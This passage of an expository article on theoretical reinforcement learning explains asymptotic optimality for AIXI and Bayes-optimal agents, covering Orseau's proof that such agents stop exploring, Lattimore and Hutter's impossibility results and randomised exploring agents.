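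Lattimore and Hutter report that Hutter nonetheless conjectured in his later book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable stochastic environments. Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010.

### Learning the value of one's own policy

The part of the argument that does hold is now known as on-policy value convergence. In the general form that Leike gives, any policy π acts in any environment μ of the class, and with probability one

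V(π, ξ | hₜ) − V(π, μ | hₜ) → 0.

The proof starts from the mixture ξ being a weighted average that includes μ. The mixture therefore gives every history at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it, and anything with probability zero under ξ has probability zero under μ. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins showed in 1962 that forecasts related in this way merge, meaning that, with probability one, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event in the remaining future, however distant, shrinks to zero. Value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, so the values under ξ and μ differ by at most this amount, and the gap between them also shrinks to zero.

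Such convergence requires only that the prior give the true environment some weight. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, emphasise that the environment doesn't have to be stationary, Markov or ergodic.

But both values in the formula belong to the same policy. AIXI learns to predict correctly how much reward its own policy will collect, but it may still be badly wrong about what other policies would collect. For example, the bandit player who wrongly abandons machine B predicts the payouts from machine A perfectly.

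### The self-optimizing theorem

Hutter's paper on Bayes-mixtures gives a condition under which a Bayes-optimal agent's value approaches the best possible value. The condition involves a series of comparison policies, the k-th of which takes over from the agent at step k. If, in every environment of the class, the k-th policy's shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero with probability one as k grows, then the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall also goes to zero with probability one in every environment of the class. Hutter calls policies whose shortfall goes to zero in this way self-optimizing.

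For the proof, let Dₖ(ν) be the shortfall that the Bayes-optimal policy would have at step k if ν were the true environment, and let Cₖ(ν) be the same for the k-th comparison policy. Then

w(μ | hₖ) · Dₖ(μ) ≤ Σ w(ν | hₖ) · Dₖ(ν) ≤ Σ w(ν | hₖ) · Cₖ(ν).

The first inequality holds because the left side is one term of the sum and no term is negative. By linearity, the difference between the two sums is how much the Bayes-optimal policy beats the comparison policy in the mixture. That difference can't be negative, so the second inequality holds too.

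The proof still has to show that the right-hand sum goes to zero and that the posterior weight of μ doesn't. The ratio w(μ)/w(μ | hₖ) equals ξ(hₖ)/μ(hₖ). If μ is the true environment, the expected next value of this ratio is at most its current value. A non-negative quantity with this property converges to a finite limit with probability one, so the posterior weight of μ stays away from zero.

To show that the sum vanishes, Hutter cites a lemma about averages with fixed weights, but posterior weights change. The step still holds with a little more argument. Each term vanishes because either Cₖ(ν) goes to zero on the actual history, or that history belongs to a set with probability zero under ν and Bayes' rule sends the weight of ν to zero. This covers any finite number of environments. The finite set can be chosen so that the remaining environments start with as small a total weight as one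 likes, and when μ is the true environment, their combined weight is unlikely ever to grow by a large factor.

A version for agents with a fixed lifetime shows how much the prior can weaken the guarantee. If some policy comes within Δ of the best total reward in every environment, the Bayes-optimal policy comes within Δ/w(μ) in the true environment μ, where w(μ) is the prior weight of μ. If that weight is 2^(−20), the guarantee is about a million times looser.

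### The history on which the condition must hold

The theorem's proof compares two policies after the same history hₖ, the one that the Bayes-optimal agent has produced. The comparison policies must therefore do well when they take over from that agent, whatever it has or hasn't learned. This means the theorem doesn't show that if any agent is asymptotically optimal in a class, the Bayes-optimal agent is too. Leike calls the theorem a source of "great confusion" because the statement in Hutter's book isn't explicit about where the histories come from. Hutter noted in the earlier paper that this history is hard to characterise, so in practice one usually has to prove the condition for all sequences of actions.

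Sunehag and Hutter (2012) remark in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* that a Bayesian agent can fail to be asymptotically optimal even in a finite class of deterministic environments that all have positive weight. This can happen with just two environments, each with two machines. Machine A always gives a reward of 0.5, and machine B always gives 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. An agent that tries B once and then keeps the better machine is strongly asymptotically optimal. For a Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.9 that gives the first environment a weight of 0.05, trying B has a value of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.45 ≈ 0.48, and staying with A has a value of 0.5. The agent therefore never tries B, and in the first environment its reward stays 0.5 below the optimum forever.

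The theorem doesn't apply, because the comparison policy has to start from a history in which nobody has ever played B. If it tries B at once, it loses 0.05 in value in the second environment, whether it does so at step 1 or step 1,000,000. If it stays with A, it loses 0.5 in the first environment. No policy brings both losses close to zero. An agent that tried B at the start can tell from its history which environment it is in, but the Bayes-optimal agent doesn't have that history.

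With the discount γₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)), whose horizon grows, trying B once at step k lowers the value by only 0.5/(k + 1). "Try B now" is therefore a suitable comparison policy after any history, so the theorem applies. The Bayes-optimal agent with the same prior tries B by step 37.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) states that the theorem doesn't apply to AIXI in the class of all computable environments, because that class doesn't admit self-optimizing policies. Other agents can still be weakly asymptotically optimal in this class on the histories they produce themselves.

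### Where one agent can meet both standards

Hutter applied the theorem to finite Markov decision processes that are ergodic, meaning that some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability one. In such a process, no action can make a state permanently unreachable. He also required γₖ₊₁/γₖ to approach 1, which makes the effective horizon grow without limit.

His comparison policy ignores the history before step k. From step k it acts at random for n steps, estimates the transition probabilities from what it sees, and then follows the policy that is best for those estimates. The error in the estimates is of order 1/√n, so n has to grow with k. The random phase's share of the remaining discount weight must also shrink to zero as k grows. The following table shows this share when n = √k.

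| Start of random phase (step k) | Length in steps | Share with γₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)) | Share with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% | 63.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | over 99.99% |

As the horizon grows, the estimates improve and the reward lost in obtaining them becomes negligible. Since the policy uses no earlier data, it works equally well after any history, including one produced by the Bayes-optimal agent. The condition therefore holds, and the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for any countable class of ergodic processes, such as all those with rational transition probabilities. These processes include bandits, and Hutter believed the result was new even for bandits when the agent discounts and has an unbounded horizon.

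The guarantee may not matter for a very long time. In the proof, the chance that random actions lead from one state to another could be as low as (p/A)^(S−1) over S − 1 steps, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and p the smallest non-zero transition probability. With ten states, two actions and p = 0.1, this chance is about two in a trillion.

The proof fails under geometric discounting, as the last column of the table shows. The effective horizon stays the same length, so a random phase long enough to give good estimates uses up nearly all the reward that still counts. A shorter phase uses up less reward, but its estimates stop improving. The conclusion also fails, since the player with machines A and B sometimes permanently stops playing a good machine. A comparison policy that could use earlier data would need no random phase, but a player who stopped trying B long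 ago has hardly any data about it.

Prediction tasks avoid this difficulty under any discount. Suppose that at each step the agent guesses the next symbol of a sequence, then sees the symbol and gets a reward of 1 if the guess was right. The guesses don't affect the sequence, and the agent knows what reward each guess would have earned. Hutter left the proof for such tasks to later work, but the merging argument supplies one. When the forecasts of the sequence merge, the mixture's values become accurate for all policies at once, including those the agent doesn't follow, so a policy that is best in the mixture becomes nearly best in the true environment. Because the agent doesn't need to explore, a short horizon does no harm.

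This proof works only for a class made up entirely of prediction tasks, and AIXI's class is much wider. Even when AIXI faces a pure prediction task, its prior gives weight to environments in which a guess changes what comes next. In 2000 Hutter pointed out that AIXI doesn't reduce to Solomonoff's predictor in pure prediction tasks, and he could prove only a weak error bound for AIXI, in a very limited setting.

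## The proof that a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring, 2010 to 2013

Orseau refuted Hutter's conjecture in 2010 by showing that AIXI can stay wrong forever about an action it has stopped taking. A journal article followed, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (Orseau, 2013). According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They call this somewhat surprising, since people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

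In Leike's statement of the theorem, any class that contains all computable environments includes one in which the Bayes-optimal agent's shortfall is exactly 1/2 at every step from some step t₀ onwards. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the strong, in-mean or weak sense.

### A safe reward and a long corridor

The proof begins with an environment μ that has a crossroads and two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1/2 and leaves the agent at the crossroads. The exploring action sends it into a corridor, where it gets no reward for n steps whatever it does, and then returns it to the crossroads. If the agent enters the corridor at step t, n is the effective horizon for ε = 1/t, so all but a fraction 1/t of the discount weight remaining at step t falls on the steps in the corridor.

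| Step of entry | Corridor length with γ = 0.99 | Corridor length with γₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)) | Highest possible value on entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 459 | 9,900 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 688 | 999,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,375 | about 10¹² | 0.000001 |

In μ, exploring only lowers the agent's value. An agent that always takes the safe action has value 1/2, while an agent that enters the corridor at step 1,000 has a value of at most 0.001. Being more patient doesn't help the agent, because a longer horizon also makes the corridor longer.

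### Why the agent gives up on the corridor

Suppose the Bayes-optimal agent acts in the deterministic environment μ, and its prior gives μ a weight of 0.01. Because μ is deterministic, it gives probability 1 to everything the agent sees. Bayes' rule divides the prior weight of μ by ξ(h), which is at most 1, so the posterior weight of μ never falls below 0.01.

This sets a minimum for what the agent expects at the crossroads. The policy of always taking the safe action has value 1/2 in μ, so by linearity its value in the mixture is at least 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005. The Bayes-optimal agent follows the best policy for the mixture, so it expects at least 0.005 too. (Leike cites the convexity inequality at this step, but that inequality bounds the best value from above. The lower bound comes from linearity.)

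Now suppose the agent entered the corridor infinitely often. Its true value on entering at step t is at most 1/t. By on-policy value convergence, the value it expects from its own policy eventually stays within, for example, 0.003 of the true value. On every entry after that point and after step 1,000, it would therefore expect at most 0.001 + 0.003 = 0.004. But it always expects at least 0.005 at the crossroads, so it can't enter infinitely often, and after some last visit it takes the safe action forever.

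The same reasoning works for any positive weight. The minimum is then w(μ)/2, and endless exploration would push the agent's own estimate below it.

One can also bound the number of visits directly, without the convergence theorem. Let w be the posterior weight of μ when the agent enters the corridor at some late step. Staying at the crossroads is worth at least w/2 in the mixture. Entering is worth almost nothing if the corridor turns out as μ predicts, and at most 1 otherwise. The agent therefore enters only if it assigns a probability of at least about w/2 to some outcome that μ rules out. That outcome doesn't occur, so Bayes' rule raises the weight of μ to at least about w/(1 − w/2), which lowers 1/w by at least about 1/2. If the weight starts at 0.01, then 1/w starts at 100 and can't fall below 1, so the agent can make only about 200 late visits.

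Stopping is the right decision in μ. From its last return onwards, the agent gets 1/2 at every step, which is the most it can get in μ, so its shortfall there is zero.

### The twin environment

Let t₀ be a step after the agent's last return from the corridor. A second environment, ν, is identical to μ before t₀. From t₀ onwards, ν has no corridor, and the exploring action always gives a reward of 1.

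The environments μ and ν differ only in what the exploring action does from t₀ onwards, and by then the agent has stopped taking it. The agent's history is therefore the same in both. Since a policy depends only on the history, the agent goes on collecting 1/2 at every step in ν, where it could have 1. If it breaks ties between equally good actions at random, there may be no single last step of exploration. In that case, t₀ can be chosen late enough to make the probability of any later exploration arbitrarily small, so the shortfall of 1/2 lasts forever with probability arbitrarily close to one. This also rules out all three forms.

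The environment ν must be computable to belong to every class the theorem covers. No program can compute AIXI's actions, so nobody could find t₀ by running AIXI. But the proof requires only that t₀ exist, because a program for ν can contain any particular number.

The size of the shortfall depends on the rewards in the example. If the safe action gave a reward of 0.01, the agent would still give up some reward by entering the corridor, so it would still eventually stop entering, though perhaps after many more visits. Its shortfall in the twin would then be 0.99. If the safe action gave no reward, the proof would fail, because the agent would give up nothing by exploring and would have no reason to stop.

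### The "good enough" effect

According to Leike, Orseau calls this result the "good enough" effect. At some point the agent judges its current behavior good enough and expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains. If the environment changes afterwards, the agent doesn't detect the change.

The agent can stop exploring while it still considers a large improvement quite likely. Suppose that at step 1,000, with γ = 0.99, it assigns a probability of 0.7 to μ and 0.3 to an environment in which the exploring action already gives a reward of 1 forever. Entering the corridor has a value of about 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.30, and staying has a value of 0.5. Waiting doesn't help, since the safe action gives no information and the corridor only gets longer. The agent therefore never explores again, although it believes there is a 30% chance that the exploring action would permanently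 double its reward.

In the bandit problem with machines A and B, the player with γ = 0.999 left B only when the odds that it was good had fallen below 0.0022. In μ, the agent explores only if it thinks success is about as likely as failure, however patient it is, because each attempt means giving up nearly all the reward it cares about.

Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, took AIXI's failure as evidence of how inherently hard reinforcement learning is, and proposed an agent that seeks knowledge and ignores reward. But AIXI makes no mistake by its own standard, because an unlikely twin has very little weight in its mixture. The theorem shows that a designer can't get good behavior in ν just by giving ν a small positive weight and having the agent plan Bayes-optimally.

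### Which priors and which data

The theorem covers every prior that gives μ a positive weight, however small. An optimistic prior, with most of its weight on environments in which exploring increases reward, can lead to more exploration. If μ has a weight of one in a million, the count above allows about two million late visits instead of 200. But the number is still finite, so a twin that changes after the last visit still exists.

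Giving the twin ν more prior weight does not help either, because the proof never uses that weight. The extra weight may well make the agent explore at the step when ν changes, but the new agent also makes a last visit, so it has its own twin, which changes later.

Lattimore and Hutter describe the result as one about Bayesian agents with a static prior, meaning that the designer fixes the prior at the start and only Bayes' rule changes the agent's beliefs afterwards. One could instead build an agent that occasionally shifts weight back towards environments that reward a neglected action. The theorem doesn't cover such an agent directly, since its actions needn't be optimal for any single mixture. But if the shifts make the agent asymptotically optimal, the theorem implies that it isn't Bayes-optimal under any fixed prior that is positive on the whole class.

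After its last visit to the corridor, the agent sees only a reward of 1/2 following each safe action. Both μ and ν predict this with certainty, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factor at every step. If μ was a thousand times as probable as ν at step t₀, it is still a thousand times as probable at every later step. The common defence of Bayesian methods, that enough data will overwhelm a poor prior, therefore fails here.

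Lattimore and Hutter liken the result to theorems from 1986 on inconsistent Bayesian inference, in which a learner who only observes can fail to find the truth, but they add that the details of the failure are very different. In their setting, a learner who only observes does not have this problem, because its forecasts converge to the true probabilities.

### Which discounts and which classes

Orseau's theorem is less surprising for a fixed discount factor, because the player with machines A and B already fails under geometric discounting in an ordinary bandit problem. The theorem also shows that the agent still fails with a growing horizon when the class of environments is wide enough.

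A growing horizon does make the Bayes-optimal agent asymptotically optimal in ergodic Markov decision processes, because exploration takes up a vanishing share of the horizon. This doesn't happen in μ, where the corridor grows with the horizon and always takes up nearly all of it. μ isn't a finite Markov decision process, because the corridor's length depends on when the agent enters it.

The proof requires the discount function to have a computable horizon, a condition Orseau put in the title of the 2013 article. Otherwise, no program could make the corridor the right length. All the usual discount functions meet this condition. The proof works equally well with a corridor that is longer than necessary, so a somewhat weaker condition would be enough, namely that some computable function is always at least as large as the horizon.

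The result also holds for much smaller classes than the one in the theorem. Lattimore and Hutter note that it holds even for the class of computable deterministic environments, so it doesn't depend on chance. The proof uses only μ and its possible twins, one for each value of t₀. A Bayes-optimal agent whose class contains only these environments fails in one of them, even though they are all simple and differ in a single number.

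The theorem guarantees only one bad environment for each agent, so it doesn't show that AIXI does badly in most environments or in typical ones. It also doesn't give a value for t₀, and the upper limit on the number of visits may be enormous when w(μ) is tiny. Hutter had claimed asymptotic optimality only for environments "of relevance", and it is debatable whether ν is one of them. It is common for an option to improve after being bad for a long time, and with γ = 0.99, a corridor of 688 steps at step 1,000 isn't outlandish. The example looks more contrived for an agent with a growing horizon, which would have to spend 999,000 steps in the corridor to check an option at step 1,000. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence about how a patient agent would do in environments where checking takes few steps.

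### Following the Bayes-optimal policy first

Orseau's theorem concerns agents that are exactly Bayes-optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent can still achieve almost the maximum expected reward under a given prior.

To build one, let the agent follow the Bayes-optimal policy for m steps and then switch to an asymptotically optimal policy. Call the combination π. It takes the same actions as the Bayes-optimal policy during the first m steps, so the expected rewards are the same there. The two can differ only in later rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. At the start, before anything has happened, the loss in the mixture is therefore at most the share of discount weight that remains after m steps:

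V*(ξ) − V(π, ξ) ≤ Γₘ₊₁/Γ₁.

With γ = 0.99 the share is 0.99ᵐ, which is about 0.00004 for m = 1,000 and about two in a billion for m = 2,000. With the discount γₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)) the share is 1/(m + 1), so the agent has to wait about a million steps to cut the loss to one in a million.

The first m steps don't affect asymptotic optimality, because what remains of a computable environment after m steps is itself a computable environment, and the second policy can start afresh in it. In *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues make the same point about any finite number of initial steps and conclude that an asymptotically optimal agent can be arbitrarily lazy. The second policy could be Thompson sampling, which they prove asymptotically optimal in mean under every discount function. For strong asymptotic optimality, it could be the agent from *A Strongly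 Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*.

The opposite order, in which the agent explores for m steps and is Bayes-optimal from then on, doesn't work. If the true environment is μ, its posterior weight after the exploration is at least as high as its prior weight, so the proof applies from step m + 1. The agent then enters the corridor only finitely often, and some twin changes after its last visit. Leike considers making the switching time depend on the environment, with the agent exploring until the Bayes-optimal policy's value is close enough to the best possible. He rejects the idea because the agent doesn't know the true environment and so can't tell when that has happened.

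As with the bandit player's scheduled checks, the loss is small only when measured far in advance. Suppose the agent has followed the Bayes-optimal policy for 1,000 steps in μ, is at the crossroads, and is nearly certain that the environment is μ. If the second policy now sends it into the corridor, the agent loses almost 0.5 in value by its current beliefs. Measured at step 1, the same loss is about 0.00002. An agent free to reconsider at step 1,001 would therefore cancel the switch, so the designer would have to make the switch binding.

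The designer can make the bound on the loss as small as they like, but an asymptotically optimal agent can't reach the best possible initial value in the mixture. Leike points out that a policy with exactly that value must act Bayes-optimally after every history it can reach. If it took a worse action after a history with positive probability in the mixture, its initial value would fall by that probability times the remaining discount weight times the difference in value, and all three are positive. Orseau's proof therefore applies to such a policy, so it can't be asymptotically optimal.

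### Approaching the Bayes-optimal value later

Asymptotically optimal agents also approach the Bayes-optimal standard in the long run, without any help from a switch. Let π be asymptotically optimal in mean, and let its Bayes gap after a history h be V*(ξ | h) − V(π, ξ | h), the amount by which it falls short of the best value in the mixture. Applying convexity to the first term and linearity to the second gives

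V*(ξ | h) − V(π, ξ | h) ≤ Σ w(ν | h) · [V*(ν | h) − V(π, ν | h)],

with the sum running over all the environments ν in the class. The Bayes gap is therefore at most the posterior-weighted average of the agent's shortfalls in the separate environments.

The next step is to average both sides over the histories that π produces in the mixture. By Bayes' rule, w(ν | h) · ξ(h) = w(ν) · ν(h), so the posterior weights turn back into prior weights and each shortfall becomes an average over the histories that π produces in that environment:

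E_ξ[Bayes gap at step t] ≤ Σ w(ν) · E_ν[shortfall in ν at step t].

Leike uses the same averaging step in his proof about Thompson sampling. Since π is asymptotically optimal in mean, every expected shortfall on the right goes to zero. No shortfall exceeds 1 and the prior weights add up to 1, so the sum goes to zero too.

This result concerns histories drawn from the mixture, but it carries over to the true environment μ because the expected Bayes gap there is at most 1/w(μ) times the expected gap in the mixture. If w(μ) = 0.01, for example, an expected gap of 0.00001 in the mixture means an expected gap of at most 0.001 in μ. The same calculation with running averages covers agents that are only weakly asymptotically optimal.

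The argument holds for any prior that gives every environment in the class positive probability. Two designers with different priors may build Bayes-optimal agents that disagree forever. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean eventually comes close to the best value by both designers' standards, although the factor 1/w(μ) can make this take much longer by one standard than by the other.

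A Bayes-optimal agent doesn't approach asymptotic optimality in the same way. Its Bayes gap is always zero, but this doesn't constrain the right side of the inequality. For example, the agent that stayed at the crossroads has a Bayes gap of zero, but it gave a probability of 0.3 to the better environment, where its shortfall is 0.5. The average on the right is therefore 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and it stays there because the agent learns nothing more.

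### Where the two standards still collide

An asymptotically optimal agent in μ must, with probability one, return to the corridor infinitely often. Otherwise it would have a positive probability of stopping by some step t₀, and in the twin for that t₀ it would fall short by 1/2 forever with that probability. Each late visit is a mistake by the agent's own beliefs, because it expects almost nothing from entering and at least w(μ)/2 from staying out. These substantial departures from Bayes-optimality never stop, but if the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, its expected Bayes gap goes to zero, so the probability that it enters at a given step must also go to zero.

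Kim and Lee (2026) prove in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that a single agent can come close to both standards in very general environments. Their agent, AIQI, doesn't model its environment. For each available action, it predicts the discounted reward it will collect over the next H steps, using a Bayesian mixture of hypotheses about its own future rewards. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a fixed probability τ it picks an action at random. They prove that for any ε above zero, there are settings under which AIQI's shortfall eventually stays within ε with probability one. With the same settings, its value also comes within ε of the best possible value in the mixture environment ξ.

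The proof depends on a demanding condition that game theorists call a grain of truth. AIQI's hypotheses must include the correct one about its own future rewards, which depend on its policy and therefore on the hypotheses. Kim and Lee satisfy the condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. AIQI is guaranteed to come only within ε of optimal, partly because it never reduces τ, the rate at which it acts at random, even when its predictions give it no reason to keep doing so.

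## What asymptotic optimality demands, and when no agent can meet it, 2011 to 2013

An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep exploring forever, because its environment might change after its last check. In the twin environments of Orseau's proof, a check can be short because one exploratory step after the change reveals the better reward. Other environments require much longer checks. In 2011, Lattimore and Hutter proved that an agent can lose so much reward during these checks that making them prevents it from being asymptotically optimal.

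### A path that unlocks at an unknown time

Leike gives an example in which the agent can either stay where it is, for a small reward of ε/2 per step, or set out along a path. The path gives no reward for n steps, where n is the effective horizon for ε at the moment the agent sets out. In one environment, the path never leads to a reward. The class also contains one environment for every time step k, in which an agent that walks the whole path gets a reward of 1 at every step from then on, but only if it set out at step k or later.

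With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, staying yields a reward of 0.05 and the path is 230 steps long. About a tenth of the discount weight lies beyond step 230, so setting out has a value of about 0.1 once the path is unlocked, and an agent that stays at the start falls short by 0.05. The agent can't find out whether the path is unlocked by walking 200 steps and turning back, because locked and unlocked paths look the same until the end. A full walk that begins at step t and ends without reward rules out only the unlocking times up to t, which leaves infinitely many. The agent therefore has to walk the whole path infinitely often. If the path is locked, each walk lowers the agent's value when it sets out from 0.05 to about 0.005.

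Exploring for a whole effective horizon is enough for a given ε, because the rewards beyond the horizon add at most ε in total to the agent's value. But an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually bring its shortfall below every ε. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 230 steps for ε = 0.1, 459 for ε = 0.01 and 688 for ε = 0.001. So even an agent with a fixed discount factor needs longer and longer stretches of exploration, although they can lengthen very slowly.

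An agent can explore for long stretches and still fail, since it may try the wrong actions. *Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) proposes a measure of how much an agent has explored its environment class. Unlike information gain, a common measure of learning, it takes rewards into account. The resulting exploration criterion is necessary and sufficient for asymptotic optimality.

### Why deterministic agents can't be strongly optimal

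Lattimore and Hutter's theorem has three parts, all about the class of deterministic computable environments. The first is that no deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action after the same history, is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class if the discount function is computable.

The proof uses an environment μ with two actions. "Up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0, so the best value is 1/2. A test is an unbroken run of downs just long enough to cover more than a quarter of the discount weight remaining at its start. With γ = 0.99, a test takes 29 steps.

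Suppose a deterministic policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal. Whenever π begins a test that it will complete, it gets no reward for a quarter of the remaining weight and at most 1/2 for the rest. Its value is at most 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, which is 1/8 below the best. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy can fall this far short only finitely often, so from some step T on, π never begins a test that it completes.

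A second environment, ν, is identical to μ before step T. From T onwards, up still gives a reward of 1/2, and down gives 0 until the agent completes a test that it began at T or later. The step that completes the test gives 1, and so does every later down.

In ν, π receives the same rewards as in μ, so it takes the same actions and never completes a test. Its value is therefore at most 1/2. An agent that played only down from any step after T would get no reward for fewer steps than a test lasts, then a reward of 1 at every step. With γ = 0.99, it would get no reward for 28 steps and have a value of about 0.755. Under any discount function, its value would be at least 3/4. So π falls short of the optimal value in ν by at least 1/4 at every step from T onwards, which contradicts the assumption that π is strongly asymptotically optimal.

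As with Orseau's twin, the proof requires only that T exist. But the program for ν has to calculate how long a test is, so the discount function must be computable. Lattimore and Hutter think strongly optimal policies probably exist for some incomputable discount functions, but expect those functions to be unrealistic.

Orseau's agent stops exploring because it is Bayes-optimal, whereas π may form its beliefs in any way or have none. π has to stop testing only because it must be strongly optimal in μ, and stopping makes it fail in ν.

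### Why computable agents can't be weakly optimal

The second part of the theorem covers deterministic policies that a program can carry out. For any such policy, there is an environment that runs the same program to compute the policy's next action, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. This environment is computable because the policy is. The policy receives 0 at every step, while an agent that always took a different action would receive 1. The shortfall is 1 at every step, whatever the discount function, so the policy isn't even weakly asymptotically optimal.

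Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a program with a random number generator could do better, though they thought it unlikely. A small change to the argument rules this out too, provided that a program can calculate the policy's action probabilities to any desired accuracy after every history. With two actions, the environment can estimate both probabilities to within 0.05 and give a reward of 1 only for the action with the lower estimate. The agent takes this action with probability at most 0.55, so its expected reward is at least 0.45 below the optimum at every step. So computable agents cannot meet even a relaxed standard that allows a small permanent shortfall, such as 0.1.

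Lattimore and Hutter constructed a weakly asymptotically optimal agent for geometric discounting, but it is incomputable. When it isn't exploring, it goes through a list of environments and plans with the first one that fits its history. No program can produce this list, because it must contain exactly the programs that always give an answer, and no general method can tell these from programs that sometimes run forever.

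Incomputable agents differ in how well a program can approximate them. Leike describes a weakly asymptotically optimal agent that is limit computable, meaning a program can keep guessing the agent's next action and eventually settle on the right one. Nobody can tell in general when the guesses have settled. AIXI isn't limit computable, but for any ε > 0, some limit-computable agent comes within ε of AIXI's value in the mixture.

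### When the horizon grows too fast

The third part of the theorem is that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly asymptotically optimal under the discount γₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)). With this discount, an agent must explore for more than the vanishing fraction of time that weak asymptotic optimality allows for mistakes.

The proof again begins with an environment in which up gives a reward of 1/2, but this time down gives 1/4. A test now consists of playing down from some step t to step 2t, so it lasts about as long as the agent has already been running. For example, a test that begins at step 1,000 takes about 1,000 steps.

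Half of the remaining discount weight falls on the test, so the agent's shortfall is at least 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 when the test begins. The shortfall can fall steadily to 0 as less of the test remains, so its average over the test is at least about 1/16. When the test ends, it makes up half of all the steps so far, so the running average of the shortfall is then at least about 1/32, however late the test takes place. A weakly optimal policy can therefore complete only finitely many tests.

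In the twin environment, once an agent completes a test that begins after the policy's last test, every later down earns a reward of 1. The policy never completes such a test, so its value stays at or below 1/2. An agent that played only down would get 1/4 for half of the remaining weight and 1 for the other half, a value of 5/8. The policy's shortfall is therefore at least 1/8 from some step onwards, so the running average of the shortfall can't go to zero.

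Geometric discounting avoids this problem because the tests don't have to grow as fast as the agent's age. With γ = 0.99, each 29-step test loses 14.5 in reward in the environment where down gives none. Under geometric discounting, the shortfalls that a loss causes add up to no more than the loss itself. If the agent begins tests at steps 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and so on, it makes ten in the first million steps, and the running average of the shortfall is then at most about 0.00015. The gaps between tests keep doubling, so the average goes to zero even if the tests slowly become longer.

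Lattimore and Hutter asked for a complete classification of the discount functions that allow weak asymptotic optimality. Lattimore's 2013 doctoral thesis, *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, gave most of the answer. As Leike states the result, no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments if, for some ε, the effective horizon at step t, divided by t, doesn't tend to zero. If this ratio tends to zero for every ε, and the horizon never shrinks, an agent called BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal.

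The following table gives the horizon for ε = 0.01 under three discount functions.

| Discount function | Horizon at step 1,000 | Horizon at step 1,000,000 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| γₜ = 0.99ᵗ | 459 | 459 | None |
| γₜ = e^(−√t)/√t | About 310 | About 9,230 | Like √t |
| γₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)) | 99,000 | 99,000,000 | Like t |

Only the last function rules out a weakly optimal deterministic policy. Leike notes that power discounting, γₜ = t^(−β) with β above 1, has the same effect because its horizon also grows like t.

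### What randomness changes

The first and third parts of the theorem depend on the policy being deterministic. When a deterministic agent begins a test that it will complete, its value already reflects all the reward it will lose by testing. A randomised agent can decide at each step whether to continue, so its value is an average over all the ways those decisions might turn out, and in most of them it soon stops testing.

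According to *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, the main advantage of randomised policies is that the probability of exploring can go to zero while the exploration never ends. Its example is an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t. This agent explores infinitely often but makes only finitely many long tests. If the decisions are independent, the probability of exploring at both step t and step t + 1 is 1/(t(t + 1)). These probabilities add up to 1, so the agent almost certainly makes only finitely many tests of even two steps.

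The probability of exploring therefore has to fall more slowly. With γ = 0.99, an agent could play down with probability t^(−1/29) at step t. A run of 29 downs starting at step t then has probability about 1/t, which is high enough for infinitely many tests. The agent's shortfall in μ still goes to zero with probability one, but extremely slowly. The agent still plays down 62% of the time at step 1,000,000, and 2% of the time only after about 10⁴⁹ steps.

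A randomized agent can also get around the third part of the theorem, in which a test lasts from step t to step 2t. Suppose that at step 2ⁿ an agent begins a test that would end at step 2ⁿ⁺¹. At each step t during the test, it gives up with probability log₂(n)/t. If it gives up, it plays up until the next test is due. It completes the nth test with probability about 1/n, so with probability one it completes infinitely many. While a test is under way, the agent can expect to give up after about t/log₂(n) more steps. This is a shrinking fraction of its horizon, so its shortfall goes to zero where down always pays 1/4, though the shortfall is still about 0.1 after a million steps. In any of the twins, the agent eventually completes a test that unlocks the reward, and it can then play down forever. It is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in all of these environments, which no deterministic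 policy is, but it isn't designed for any others.

This success depends partly on how the theory defines value. When the agent happens to complete a long test, it loses 1/4 in reward at every step, but its shortfall in value stays small because at each step it was likely to stop soon. If the agent drew all its random numbers at the start and its value were calculated given those numbers, it would be following a deterministic policy, and the theorem would apply again.

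In *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Catt (2022) likewise states that no deterministic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, but that a randomised agent called Inq is. The proof for Inq requires the horizon to stay bounded as the agent ages. Thompson sampling, which is also randomised, is optimal in mean under any discount function.

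### Choosing a class and a discount

No one can build an agent that is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, so designers can only approximate this ideal. Lattimore and Hutter don't consider this fatal. The environment that defeats a computable policy is about as complex as the policy itself and works against it at every step, and they point out that the world isn't generally adversarial in this way. But they warn that an agent's environment may contain other learning agents, which could lead to an unlimited arms race in complexity.

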